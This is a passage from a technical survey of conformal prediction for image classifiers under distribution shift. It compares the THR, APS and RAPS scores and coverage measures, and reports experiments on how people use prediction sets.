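The lowest class coverage on ImageNet-A was 0.000 for all three networks and all three scores. A single class with zero coverage is enough to produce this minimum, so it hides the difference between APS and RAPS. ImageNet-A has 37.5 images per class on average. A class of that size doesn't have zero coverage by chance, but a class with two or three images easily could.

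The lowest class coverage also depends on how many images each class has. For CLIP with THR, overall coverage was 0.877 on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings with about 50 images per class. The lowest class coverage was 0.023 on V2 and 0.182 on Sketch. If every V2 class had a true coverage of 0.877 and ten test images, the lowest measured coverage among the 1,000 classes would typically be 0.4 or 0.5. The measured 0.023 is well below that, so some V2 classes do have low coverage, but the two minimums don't show which dataset has the lower true coverage for its worst class.

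A steadier measure is the average over the weakest tenth of classes. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) use it, among other measures, in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*. They compared one common threshold with a separate threshold for each class, computing both from source images at a 90% target. The three image experiments used fixed CLIP classifiers. The arrows lead from the common threshold to the separate ones.

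| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Weakest class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, added noise | 100 | 0.838 → 0.824 | 0.564 → 0.706 | 0.387 → 0.669 | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 65 | 0.981 → 0.974 | 0.815 → 0.893 | 0.192 → 0.864 | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 345 | 0.972 → 0.945 | 0.869 → 0.780 | 0.456 → 0.617 | 4.9 → 13.9 |

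On Office-Home, overall coverage was far above the target, presumably because CLIP classifies photographs more accurately than clip art, yet one class had a coverage of 0.192. Han and colleagues averaged each class's coverage over ten splits before selecting the lowest, so one unlucky split can't explain the low figure. An evaluator who looked only at overall coverage would have concluded that the sets were too large.

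Separate thresholds helped on the first two shifts. On DomainNet they raised coverage for the weakest class but lowered it for the weakest tenth, and the sets nearly tripled in size. The evaluator could not have predicted which outcome to expect from the source thresholds alone.

### Why unlabelled images cannot settle class coverage

Han and colleagues prove a more general limit. Without restrictions on how the labels relate to the new images, two situations can produce exactly the same data but require different thresholds, even with unlimited labelled source images and unlimited unlabelled images from the new conditions.

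Suppose 10% of the new photographs are night shots, and the base model gives "fox" a very low probability on all of them, below the threshold that covers 90% of daytime foxes. Daytime foxes make up 5% of all photographs. In one case, no night shot shows a fox, and in the other, every night shot does, but the pictures are so dark that nobody could tell the two cases apart without labels.

In situation two, night shots account for two thirds of all foxes. To cover 90% of foxes, the sets may miss at most 15% of those at night, so they must include "fox" on at least 85% of night shots. A method without labels cannot tell which situation it is in. If it is to cover foxes in both, it must include "fox" just as often in situation one, where the label is never right. That adds 0.085 useless labels to the average set. In general, if the doubtful images make up a share $m$ of all images, and a share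 $\theta$ of the class in situation two, the added set size is at least

$$\beta = \frac{m(\theta-\alpha)}{\theta} .$$

More unlabelled photographs would improve the estimate of how common night shots are, but determining whether those shots contain foxes would still require labels.

Despite this proof, label-free methods can work on some shifts. If the class proportions change but the images within each class stay the same, separate source thresholds for each class keep their guarantee. If the relation between image and label stays the same, an evaluator can reweight the source images to match the new ones. Unlabelled images can't confirm either assumption, however, because both involve labels.

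Han and colleagues then ask how many labelled images from the new conditions are enough. For one class with $m$ labelled images, the most lenient threshold the data offer is the lowest true-label probability among them. It covers less than 90% of the class only if all $m$ images come from the best-scoring 90%, and the chance of that is $0.9^m$. To be 95% confident about all $K$ classes at once, they require

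$$0.9^m \le \frac{0.05}{2K} ,$$

where the factor 2 reserves half of the permitted failures for thresholds that are too lenient. This gives 74 images per class for 60 classes and 91 for 345. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it gives 101, or 101,000 labelled images in total, whereas ImageNet-V2 has ten per class. With fewer images, the procedure puts the class into every set, which is safe and useless.

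Those counts make a useful threshold possible, but an accurate one requires more labels. For a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ on every threshold, the number of labels per class grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^{-2}\log K$. Han and colleagues prove that no procedure with equal, fixed numbers of images per class can improve on this rate. Halving the tolerance requires four times as many labels. Going from 10 classes to 1,000 takes about three times as many labels per class, or 300 times as many overall.

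If an evaluator labels random images instead of a fixed number per class, rare classes get too few labels. In one simulation with 345 classes, the most common class was ten times as frequent as the rarest. Dividing 31,395 labels equally would have given every class a usable threshold, but when the images were drawn at random, 59% of the classes on average did not get one.

High confidence also makes the sets larger. On recordings of human movements in 60 classes, the procedure with 79 labels per class returned sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary per-class calibration on the same labels. With 149 labels per class, they were 2.25 times as large.

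This experiment also shows how binomial error accumulates across classes. The procedure guarantees, with 95% confidence, a true coverage of at least 0.90 in all 60 classes. Measured coverage was above 0.90 in every class in 81% of trials with 99 labels per class and in 78% of trials with 149. This is consistent with the guarantee because a class whose true coverage is slightly above 0.90 can easily measure below it on a small test sample. With more labels, the thresholds become less conservative and true coverage moves closer to 0.90, so measured coverage falls below 0.90 more often.

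### Coverage by reliability

Class coverage can't show whether the sets fail on blurred pictures, because a sharp and a blurred photograph of the same dog belong to the same class. To check for this, an evaluator has to group images by how hard they are for the base model.

In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) train a second model, the *audit model*, to make these groups. They split the labelled images from the new conditions into two parts. They use one part to train the audit model to predict whether the base model's top label is right, based on the image and signals such as the base model's highest probability. They use the other part to set the thresholds.

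They use the audit model in two ways. First, when there are only two labels, its estimated probability $\hat r(x)$ that the top label is right can replace the base model's probabilities. The top label gets $\hat r(x)$ and the other gets $1-\hat r(x)$, and SplitCP on the second part of the data then guarantees overall coverage. Second, they keep the base model's scores and let the threshold depend on whether $\hat r(x)$ is above or below chosen cut-offs. Cut-offs at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 give six overlapping groups, and the method guarantees the target coverage in each.

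These are groups by estimated reliability, and the estimates can be wrong. For a group defined by the true reliability, Zhou and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\frac{(1+\alpha)\,P(\text{wrong side of the cut-off})}{P(\text{group})} .$$

If the audit model puts 2% of all images on the wrong side, a group that contains 20% of the images is still guaranteed 79% coverage at a 90% target. For a group with 5% of the images, the guarantee drops to 46%. Finer groups come closer to a guarantee for individual images, but each has fewer calibration images, which makes the sets more conservative.

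Because the method calibrates on target data, its overall coverage is not evidence of robustness. However, an evaluator can also use its type of audit model to measure the coverage of any method, by training the model on some of the labelled shifted images, grouping the rest by estimated reliability, and measuring coverage in each group.

### Grouping by set size and by difficulty

A common shortcut, known as SSCV, groups images by the size of their prediction sets, assuming that large sets indicate hard images, and reports the largest deviation from target coverage in any group. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations*, object that the groups can contain extremely different numbers of images. A group with most of the images will have coverage close to the target simply because overall coverage is close to it, while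 a tiny group can have almost any coverage.

Suppose only four test images have sets of more than 100 labels, and the true coverage for such images is exactly 0.90. There is a 34% chance of at least one miss, which gives a measured deviation of 0.15 or more, and a 5% chance of at least two, which gives 0.40 or more. Since SSCV is the largest deviation across set-size groups, those four images could determine its value for a test set of 10,000.

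Grouping images by set size has two further drawbacks. The groups depend on each method's own set sizes, so the scores of two methods are computed on different groups of images. THR can also return empty sets, and coverage in the group of empty sets always deviates from the target by 0.90.

Grouping images by the rank of the true label makes the groups uneven, because a classifier with 80% accuracy ranks the true label first on 80% of images. Jang and Lee instead add small random noise to each image and measure how similar the base model's output stays. They sort the images by this similarity, treating those with stable outputs as easy, and divide them into groups of equal size. In their tests, the true label ranked higher on average in the easier groups. Equal groups also limit random variation in measured coverage. With 10,000 images in ten groups and a 90% target, each group's coverage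 has a standard deviation of about 0.009, and the largest of the ten deviations would typically be below 0.02.

The measured deviations on unshifted ImageNet were much larger. Averaged over nine base models, the largest deviation in any group was 0.304 for THR, 0.155 for RAPS and 0.065 for APS. At a 90% target, a group can exceed the target by at most 0.10, so the THR figure must come mainly from groups with coverage of around 60%. Jang and Lee's own method, which computes a separate threshold for each difficulty group, reduced the THR figure to 0.050. Part of that improvement is expected, because the method calibrates on the same kind of groups used to measure the deviation. An audit model trained on separate images would provide a more independent test.

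Under a shift, an evaluator who groups images by difficulty also has to choose the cut-offs between groups. Dividing the shifted images into new equal groups keeps every group large, but the hardest tenth may then be much harder than the hardest tenth of the unshifted images. Keeping the original cut-offs makes the groups comparable but uneven in size, so the evaluator needs to report the number of images in each group alongside its coverage.

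## Measuring set size

Average set size depends on both the score and the images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the same base model can return fewer than two labels per set with THR and more than 90 with APS, at the same coverage. An evaluator therefore needs to know how each score builds its sets before interpreting their size.

### APS and RAPS

THR judges each label by its own probability. APS (adaptive prediction sets), which Romano, Sesia and Candès introduced in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020), adds probabilities up:

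1. For each calibration image, rank the labels from most to least probable.
2. Add up the probabilities from the top of the ranking down to and including the true label. This sum is the image's score.
3. Sort the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold.
4. For a new image, go down the ranking and keep every label whose running total is no higher than the threshold.

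With 19 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the second-highest score, and the coverage guarantee follows from the same counting argument as for THR.

RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty for low-ranked labels. If $\hat p_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest probability, the label at rank $r$ gets the score

$$s_r = \sum_{j=1}^{r} \hat p_{(j)} + \lambda \max(0,\, r - k_{\text{reg}}) .$$

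The first $k_{\text{reg}}$ ranks carry no penalty, and each rank after that costs $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0$, RAPS is the same as APS.

The table below applies all three scores to an invented photograph with five possible labels, using $\lambda = 0.1$, $k_{\text{reg}} = 2$ and invented thresholds.

| Label | THR score | APS score | RAPS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
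| Basset hound | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Bloodhound | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Foxhound | 0.08 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| Dachshund | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Threshold | at least 0.22 | at most 0.90 | at most 0.95 |
| Set size | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the dog is a bloodhound, only the APS set contains the true label.

Papers use two versions of APS, and the set sizes they produce aren't directly comparable. Kasa and Taylor's formula counts all of the label's own probability in the score, while Huang and colleagues and Fillioux and colleagues count only a random fraction of it. The difference matters most when the base model is confident. If the model gives the true label a probability of 0.999, the first version produces a score of 0.999, and the second produces a score anywhere between 0 and 0.999. Accurate models are confident about most images, so the first version can push the threshold very close to 1,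 which adds many improbable labels to the sets for images the model is less certain about.

### Six networks at a 90% target

In 2023, Kasa and Taylor tested the three scores on six networks: two ResNets, two vision transformers (ViT) pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, and two DeiTs, which are transformers trained only on ordinary ImageNet. S and B stand for the smaller and larger versions. Kasa and Taylor set the thresholds using ordinary ImageNet photographs and used the same thresholds for every shifted test set.

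In the table, arrows lead from the value on ordinary ImageNet to the value on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renderings. The last three columns show the number of labels per prediction set, with coverage on ImageNet-R in brackets. Coverage on ordinary ImageNet was between 0.898 and 0.900 throughout.

| Base model | Accuracy | THR | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76% → 36% | 2.05 → 3.37 (0.504) | 3.78 → 3.49 (0.489) | 9.06 → 26.55 (0.710) |
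| ResNet-152 | 78% → 41% | 1.79 → 2.74 (0.534) | 2.98 → 3.14 (0.528) | 6.37 → 22.72 (0.723) |
| DeiT-S | 81% → 46% | 1.42 → 1.39 (0.508) | 2.09 → 5.25 (0.588) | 90.53 → 73.53 (0.851) |
| DeiT-B | 84% → 53% | 1.24 → 1.01 (0.554) | 1.59 → 3.66 (0.626) | 11.59 → 43.12 (0.809) |
| ViT-S | 81% → 46% | 1.37 → 1.32 (0.516) | 1.72 → 3.59 (0.592) | 4.53 → 26.30 (0.777) |
| ViT-B | 85% → 57% | 1.19 → 0.95 (0.581) | 1.54 → 3.20 (0.679) | 4.64 → 27.47 (0.836) |

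No combination reached the target coverage on ImageNet-R. With ViT-B, moving from THR to RAPS raised coverage by about 10 percentage points and added a little over two labels per set. Moving from RAPS to APS raised coverage by another 16 points but added 24 labels. A fair comparison of the scores has to hold coverage equal, because a more lenient THR threshold would also have raised coverage. The higher coverage of APS therefore doesn't make it the better score.

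THR does poorly with ViT-B, even for such small sets. Its coverage of 0.581 is barely above the network's accuracy of 0.568, so returning only the top label for every image would have given almost the same coverage.

### Empty sets

If the sets hold 0.95 labels on average, at least 5% of them are empty, because every other set holds at least one label. The share is higher if some sets hold more than one label. For example, if 20% of the sets held two labels and none held more, 25% would be empty. An empty set always misses the true label, so coverage can't exceed the share of non-empty sets.

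Siahkali and colleagues report a more extreme case. They calibrated on ordinary MNIST digits with a coverage target of 80% and tested on altered ones. At the strongest shift in their main results, coverage was 24% and the sets contained 0.41 labels on average, so at least 59% of them were empty.

Empty sets also occur without a shift when the base model's accuracy is higher than the target coverage. On CIFAR-10, Fillioux and colleagues set a target of 95% for DINOv2-G, a large pre-trained network with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.993. The THR sets averaged 0.95 labels. A THR set is empty when the threshold rejects the top label, and to miss 5% of the true labels, the threshold had to reject many top labels that were correct. The share of empty sets under a shift is therefore hard to interpret without the share on unshifted images.

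An evaluator can add the top label to every empty set. This never lowers coverage, and it increases the average size by the share of sets that were empty. But it raises coverage above the target on unshifted images, so a report needs to state the rule and give results with the rule applied for both shifted and unshifted images.

### Long tails of small probabilities

DeiT-S and ViT-S both classify 81.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, and their THR sets are about the same size. But their APS sets average 90.53 and 4.53 labels, respectively, probably because the two networks differ in how they distribute the probability left over after the top few labels.

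Suppose the top label has a probability of 0.85, and APS includes labels while the running total is at most 0.95. If five other labels have a probability of 0.03 each, the running totals are 0.85, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94 and 0.97, so the set contains four labels. If the remaining 0.15 is instead spread evenly over 999 labels, each adds about 0.00015, and the set contains 667 labels. With a THR threshold of 0.10, the set contains one label in both cases.

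Three experiments support this explanation. Fillioux and colleagues compared CLIP with a ViT-B trained on ImageNet's labels. The ViT-B was more accurate and had smaller THR sets (2.36 labels against CLIP's 3.03), but its APS sets were about four times as large (38.75 against 9.50). An image-by-image comparison showed that the difference came from a large group of images, not a few outliers. The researchers also flattened DINOv2-B's probabilities slightly, without changing the ranking of the labels. The model's APS sets grew from 7.50 to 10.46 labels, while its THR sets stayed at 1.36.

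Huang and colleagues removed the probabilities from APS, so that the score depended only on a label's rank and a random number. For an Inception network, this cut the average set size from 88.18 labels to 6.33 at the same target coverage.

The rank-only score can also produce sets that are small on average but no larger for hard images than for easy ones. Suppose the true label is among the top two for 88% of images and among the top three for 92%. To reach 90% coverage, the method gives three labels to a random half of the images and two to the other half, regardless of difficulty. Huang and colleagues developed SAPS, which keeps the highest probability in its score, to restore some of the difference in set size between easy and hard images. Across their ImageNet models, average set size at a 90% target was 20.95 labels for APS, 3.29 for RAPS and 2.98 for SAPS.

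### Summaries beyond the mean

The three invented methods below have the same average set size on a problem with 1,000 labels.

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets returned | Three labels for every image | One label for 99.8% of images, 1,000 for the rest | None for 25%, one for 50%, ten for 25% |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Median | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 95th percentile | 3 | 1 | 10 |
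| Empty sets | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Single-label sets | 0% | 99.8% | 50% |
| Sets above 100 labels | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |

Method C can't exceed 75% coverage, whatever labels its sets contain. Method B's sets are nearly always as small as possible, but occasionally one is useless.

A good report gives the mean and median set size, the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the shares of empty, single-label and very large sets. Evaluators should choose the cutoff for "very large" before the test. For THR, the shares are usually more informative than the median, which is often 1 with or without a shift. The upper percentiles matter more for APS, whose mean may depend on a minority of very large sets.

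Those huge sets also make the mean less precise. If set sizes have a standard deviation of $s$ and the $m$ test images are independent, the standard error of the mean is $s/\sqrt{m}$. For method B, $s$ is about 45, so even 10,000 test images give a standard error of 0.45 labels. A second test set of the same kind could easily give a mean of 2.6 or 3.4, though the median would almost certainly still be 1.

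### Why sets grow or shrink at a fixed threshold

Kasa and Taylor report that prediction sets grow under shift, but on ImageNet-R the sets grew in only 12 of their 18 combinations of network and score and shrank in the other six.

The dog photograph shows how both outcomes can occur. Suppose blur spreads the base model's probabilities more evenly over the five labels, while the thresholds stay at 0.22 for THR, 0.90 for APS and 0.95 for RAPS.

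| Photograph | Probabilities | THR | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Slightly blurred | 0.30, 0.25, 0.23, 0.11, 0.11 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Badly blurred | 0.21, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.19 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

With THR, a little blur raises a third label's probability above the threshold, and more blur lowers every label's probability below it. The amount of blur at which sets start to shrink depends on the threshold. If four labels each have a probability of 0.25, a threshold of 0.04 admits all four and a threshold of 0.30 admits none. More accurate networks tend to give true labels higher probabilities and so have higher thresholds. This probably explains why the ResNets' sets grew on ImageNet-R while the transformers' sets shrank.

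APS has no such turning point. If the base model gave all 1,000 labels the same probability, an APS set with a threshold of 0.95 would contain 950 of them, and it would have a good chance of containing the true label simply because it was so large.

RAPS limits this growth. Only labels whose rank is less than $k_{\text{reg}} + \tau/\lambda$ can enter the set, where $\tau$ is now the RAPS threshold. With $\lambda = 0.1$, $k_{\text{reg}} = 2$ and $\tau = 1$, a set can hold at most 11 labels, however uncertain the base model is.

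APS helps much less when the base model is confident and wrong. On ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, the ResNet-50's APS sets averaged 16 labels but had a coverage of only 0.203.

### Stable size and falling coverage

Set size is the number of labels in a prediction set, whether or not the true label is among them. Monitoring average size alone can therefore miss a drop in coverage. ViT-B's THR sets averaged 1.19 labels on ordinary ImageNet and 1.20 on ImageNet-A, but coverage fell from 0.900 to 0.486.

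Siahkali and colleagues saw something similar on CIFAR-100 with a fixed threshold and an 80% target. As they strengthened the shift, coverage fell from 75% to 56%, while the average set grew only from 4.5 to 5.0 labels.

They also prove that, for the simplest form of pseudo-calibration, average set size carries no information about coverage. This method treats the base model's top labels on shifted images as true. They score each label by the negative of its margin, so the top label has the lowest score, and a label enters the set if its score is at or below the threshold. Only the top label can score low enough to pass, so each set contains either that label or nothing. At an 80% target, the top label passes for 80% of new images from the same shifted source, so the expected size is 0.80 (apart from rounding and ties), however bad the shift is. On CIFAR-100, the measured average sizes were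 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 at three strengths of shift, while coverage was 42%, 33% and 26%.

### Foundation models and results since 2025

Fillioux and colleagues tested 17 foundation models, large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data. On ordinary ImageNet with a 90% coverage target, average set sizes ranged from 1.18 to 4.24 labels for THR, 1.44 to 5.73 for RAPS and 3.83 to 14.22 for APS. All 17 models had much smaller APS sets than DeiT-S.

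The table gives the number of labels per set, with coverage in brackets, for three of the models on shifted images. The thresholds were set on ordinary ImageNet. VICReg here is a wide ResNet pre-trained without labels.

| Model and test set | THR | RAPS | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B, ImageNet | 1.36 (0.900) | 1.67 (0.900) | 7.50 (0.900) |
| DINOv2-B, ImageNet-R | 1.31 (0.867) | 1.94 (0.879) | 7.49 (0.910) |
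| DINOv2-B, ImageNet-A | 1.63 (0.646) | 3.55 (0.734) | 25.30 (0.897) |
| CLIP, ImageNet | 3.03 (0.900) | 3.73 (0.900) | 9.50 (0.901) |
| CLIP, ImageNet-R | 3.38 (0.893) | 4.13 (0.890) | 11.93 (0.930) |
| CLIP, ImageNet-A | 6.79 (0.648) | 6.45 (0.624) | 39.42 (0.912) |
| VICReg, ImageNet | 3.08 (0.900) | 3.89 (0.900) | 13.49 (0.900) |
| VICReg, ImageNet-R | 5.84 (0.761) | 5.65 (0.742) | 27.36 (0.897) |
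| VICReg, ImageNet-A | 8.43 (0.531) | 7.82 (0.511) | 59.83 (0.879) |

APS coverage was at most about two percentage points below the target, but APS needed much larger sets on ImageNet-A to achieve this. These coverages are far better than those of the 2023 networks, but the final layers may have been trained on the shifted datasets, so the improvement can't be attributed to pre-training alone. The THR set size for DINOv2-B on ImageNet-A also needs checking, because the paper gives it as 1.63 ± 1.76 even though coverage varied by only 0.001.

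Changes in set size were also a poor predictor of changes in coverage. DINOv2-B's APS sets stayed the same size on ImageNet-R, but their coverage rose slightly. On ImageNet-V2, CLIP's APS sets shrank from 9.50 labels to 6.79, and their coverage fell to 0.864.

Later work has not overturned the 2023 finding that fixed thresholds lose coverage under shift. *WQLCP* (Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) tested ResNets, ViTs and DeiTs on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The transformers did better than the ResNets but still missed the 90% target. Prediction sets were larger on the shifted images.

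*Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* (2025) studies CLIP on 15 datasets, including four shifted versions of ImageNet. It assumes that calibration and test images are exchangeable, so its results concern set size and not robustness to a shift. Its method adjusts CLIP's outputs using the calibration and test images together, and reduced average set size by roughly 15% to 20% on several versions of CLIP. Across the datasets, the reduction in size was only weakly related to the gain in accuracy, so an evaluator has to measure both.

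### Whether large sets are a fault

Researchers disagree about what larger sets under a shift mean. Kasa and Taylor call smaller sets more desirable and describe some APS sets as "impractically large", but they also argue that a good model should become more uncertain on unfamiliar images, and they treat set size as a measure of that uncertainty. Fillioux and colleagues accept somewhat larger sets in critical uses such as medical diagnosis if coverage across classes improves, and prefer smaller sets where mistakes matter less.

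*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, which introduced the audit model, argues more specifically for varying the set size. In its results for CIFAR-10 and the corrupted version of that dataset, it lists larger sets for unreliable images and smaller sets for reliable ones as a merit of the new methods. Alijani and Najjaran also want larger sets for uncertain images, but they think the growth caused by their first method makes the sets less usable in practice, and they designed a second method to reduce it.

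Results on ImageNet-W, which adds a translucent watermark to ordinary photographs, offer some support for the view that growth in set size is useful. The watermark reduced ViT-B's accuracy from 84.6% to 79.3%. The model's APS sets roughly doubled in size, from 4.64 labels to 9.01, and coverage stayed above the target, at 0.912.

Other results from the same experiments fit this view poorly. On photographs with altered contrast, DeiT-B still classified 73% correctly, yet its APS sets grew from 12 labels to 216 and coverage rose to 0.984, well above the target. DeiT-S's APS sets shrank on ImageNet-R while its accuracy nearly halved. I think these two cases rule out average size as a general measure of uncertainty. At the very least, an evaluator should compare the average size under shift only with the average on unshifted data for the same network and score.

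Sets can also grow because every image gets the same adjustment, however hard it is for the base model to classify. Alijani and Najjaran's first method measures how badly a second network reconstructs the test images, takes a high quantile of that error over the whole test set, and multiplies every score by that quantile if it is above 1. With THR, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold for every image. The growth may still reflect the severity of the shift.

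Siahkali and colleagues ran the second method, WQLCP, on their altered MNIST digits with an 80% target. At the mildest shift in their main results, it reached 99.97% coverage with sets that averaged 8.23 of the ten possible labels. Sets that large give a user very little information about which digit is in the picture. Oracle recalibration with their own score averaged 0.81 labels at 79.8% coverage. They used small classifiers and their own reconstruction network, so WQLCP may perform differently on ImageNet.

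An evaluator can test whether set size is informative about individual images by pairing every image that the base model misclassified with every image it classified correctly, then counting how often the misclassified image has the larger set, with ties counting as half. A result near 50% means that size doesn't separate the two groups, as one would expect from the rank-only version of APS. With THR, the base model is less certain about an image with an empty set than about any image with a single-label set, so the evaluator should rank empty sets as the largest in this test, not the smallest.

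## How small a set must be to help its user

A person who receives a prediction set usually has to choose one label, and a program has to take one action. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* calls the best use of a set underdefined. A set of five labels at 90% coverage doesn't give the probability that any particular label is correct, so users have to judge that themselves. Experiments are needed to measure how well they do so.

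### Sets that people may overrule

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 online participants to each label 16 ImageNet pictures from the full list of 1,000 labels. Twelve of the 16 had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. A quarter of the participants had no help. The others saw the base model's top label with its probability, its top ten labels with their probabilities, or a RAPS set without probabilities. The researchers set the RAPS threshold using ordinary photographs, with a target coverage of 95%. Participants could ignore the display and search the whole list, and they earned 25 cents for each correct answer.

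Accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top label, 64% with the top ten labels and 66% with the prediction sets. The sets had a small advantage on corrupted pictures (63%, against 59% for both other displays) and none on ordinary ones.

The effect of size appears when the pictures are split by difficulty. Zhang and colleagues called a picture hard if the base model gave its true label a probability below about 0.49. On hard ordinary photographs, where the sets averaged 8 labels, people were right 74% of the time with the sets, 65% with the top ten labels and 56% with the top label alone, though the uncertainty intervals overlap. Where the sets averaged 51.5 labels, people were right 53% of the time with them. On easy corrupted pictures, every display contained the true label, yet people did worse with the sets (79.5%) than with the top label alone (89.6%).

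The next table shows accuracy on the hard corrupted pictures. The brackets give the share of displays that contained the true label.

| Average set size | No help | Top label | Top ten | RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 24% | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) |
| 91 labels | 52% | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) |

The two rows contain different pictures, and unaided participants also did much better on the second group, so the rise from 45% to 51% is no evidence that bigger sets work better. Comparing aided and unaided participants within each row is sounder. Sets of about 30 labels nearly doubled accuracy, while sets of about 91 made no difference, although nine in ten of them contained the true label. Each group had only ten pictures, which is too few to conclude that the useful limit generally lies between 30 and 91 labels.

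In this experiment, the sets for the selected corrupted pictures contained the true label 90% to 100% of the time, so it did not test what happens when coverage falls sharply. On all pictures with the same five corruptions, coverage ranged from 72% to 91%. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether large sets still help when coverage is lower.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested whether sets that vary in size help people more than fixed-size sets with the same coverage. One task used ObjectNet photographs of household objects from awkward angles, with 20 possible labels. Participants saw each picture for 0.22 seconds. Fifty people had no help, fifty saw the base model's top three labels, and fifty saw RAPS sets calibrated to the same coverage as the top three. The RAPS sets averaged 1.68 labels. People were more accurate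 with them than with the top three, by about half a standard deviation of individual accuracy. The same held for two text tasks. There was no shift between calibration and test images.

On one of the text tasks, labelling the emotion in online comments, Cresswell and colleagues also tried a less well tuned version of RAPS. The average set grew from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, a drop that is small relative to its standard error. At any given set size, people were about equally accurate with both versions, but the less well tuned version produced fewer single-label sets, which people used best.

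Participants in these experiments knew the stated coverage and seem to have acted on it. On ObjectNet, the stated coverage was 94%, and they chose from the set 95% of the time. If a shift lowered the real coverage while the interface still showed 94%, users might trust the sets just as much, but these experiments did not test that situation.

### Sets that force a choice

Some systems don't let users pick a label outside the set. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) compared this design with one that added an "Other" option. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people on 1,200 noisy pictures with 16 possible labels. For each picture, they tested every set the base model could produce at any threshold, which gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing sets for different pictures. People did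 better with smaller sets, as long as the set contained the true label and the picture wasn't too easy.

People working alone were right 76% of the time, and the base model was right 84.8% of the time. At all the competitive error rates, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could also choose "Other". With "Other" available, they gave fewer correct answers when the true label was missing from the set than wrong answers when it was present. This only partly explains the lower accuracy, because the wrong answers include incorrect choices from within the set, which removing "Other" would not have prevented.

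The calibration and test pictures had the same level of noise, and a shift could reverse the ranking. Let $c$ be coverage. When the set contains the true label, suppose users pick it with probability $a_{\text{free}}$ if they may overrule the set and $a_{\text{forced}}$ if they may not. When the set misses the label, free users still find it with probability $b$. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{free}} = c\,a_{\text{free}} + (1-c)\,b, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{forced}} = c\,a_{\text{forced}} .$$

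With invented values of 0.85 for $a_{\text{free}}$, 0.90 for $a_{\text{forced}}$ and 0.30 for $b$, forcing users to choose from the set gives 81% accuracy at 90% coverage, compared with 79.5% when they can choose any label. At 50% coverage, forcing gives 45% and free choice gives 57.5%. The two are equally accurate at a coverage of about 86%. A real shift would probably make the pictures harder for people too and lower all three values, but forced accuracy can never exceed coverage.

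Empty sets are an exception, because Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez let people choose from all 16 labels when the set was empty. An empty set and a set with a single wrong label count equally as misses when measuring coverage, but the empty set only leaves the user without help, while the wrong label guarantees a mistake.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measured the damage directly. They define harm as a case in which a person would have been right alone but gets the answer wrong with the system. If a smaller set that still contains the true label never turns a right answer into a wrong one, the harm rate is simply

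$$P(\text{person right alone and true label outside the set}).$$

No experiment can confirm that assumption for individual people. Under it, an evaluator needs only unaided answers, the true labels and the prediction sets, so nobody has to use the system first. In the experiments, every threshold that could exclude a label caused some harm, and the most accurate thresholds exceeded a harm limit of 1%.

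If people are right alone on 76% of pictures, and this is independent of whether the set contains the correct label, the harm rate is 7.6% at 90% coverage and 38% at 50%. The real figures would be lower if the same pictures are hard for both people and the base model, as Cresswell and colleagues found. Straitouri and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the distribution of images doesn't change, but an evaluator can still measure harm on labelled images from a shifted distribution.

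### Users who get the larger sets

Prediction sets can also help some groups of people more than others, which an average doesn't show. If the base model is worse at recognising one group's images, that group needs larger sets to reach the same 90% coverage, and larger sets are harder to use. In experiments with people, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, found that equalising coverage across groups made the benefit more unequal than a single guarantee for everyone did, while equalising set size made it less unequal.

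*Beyond Procedure* (2026) takes up this finding and favours a method that groups data points for calibration by their similarity, not by which people they belong to. It argues on theoretical grounds that this narrows the gap in set size. But some images may not contain enough information for a small set. *Tilted Mondrian* (2026) uses results from information theory to explain when large sets may be unavoidable. When they are, shrinking one group's sets to match another's would lower the first group's coverage. An evaluator therefore needs both coverage and set size for each group, especially if the shift affects one group's images more.

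### Programs that act on a set

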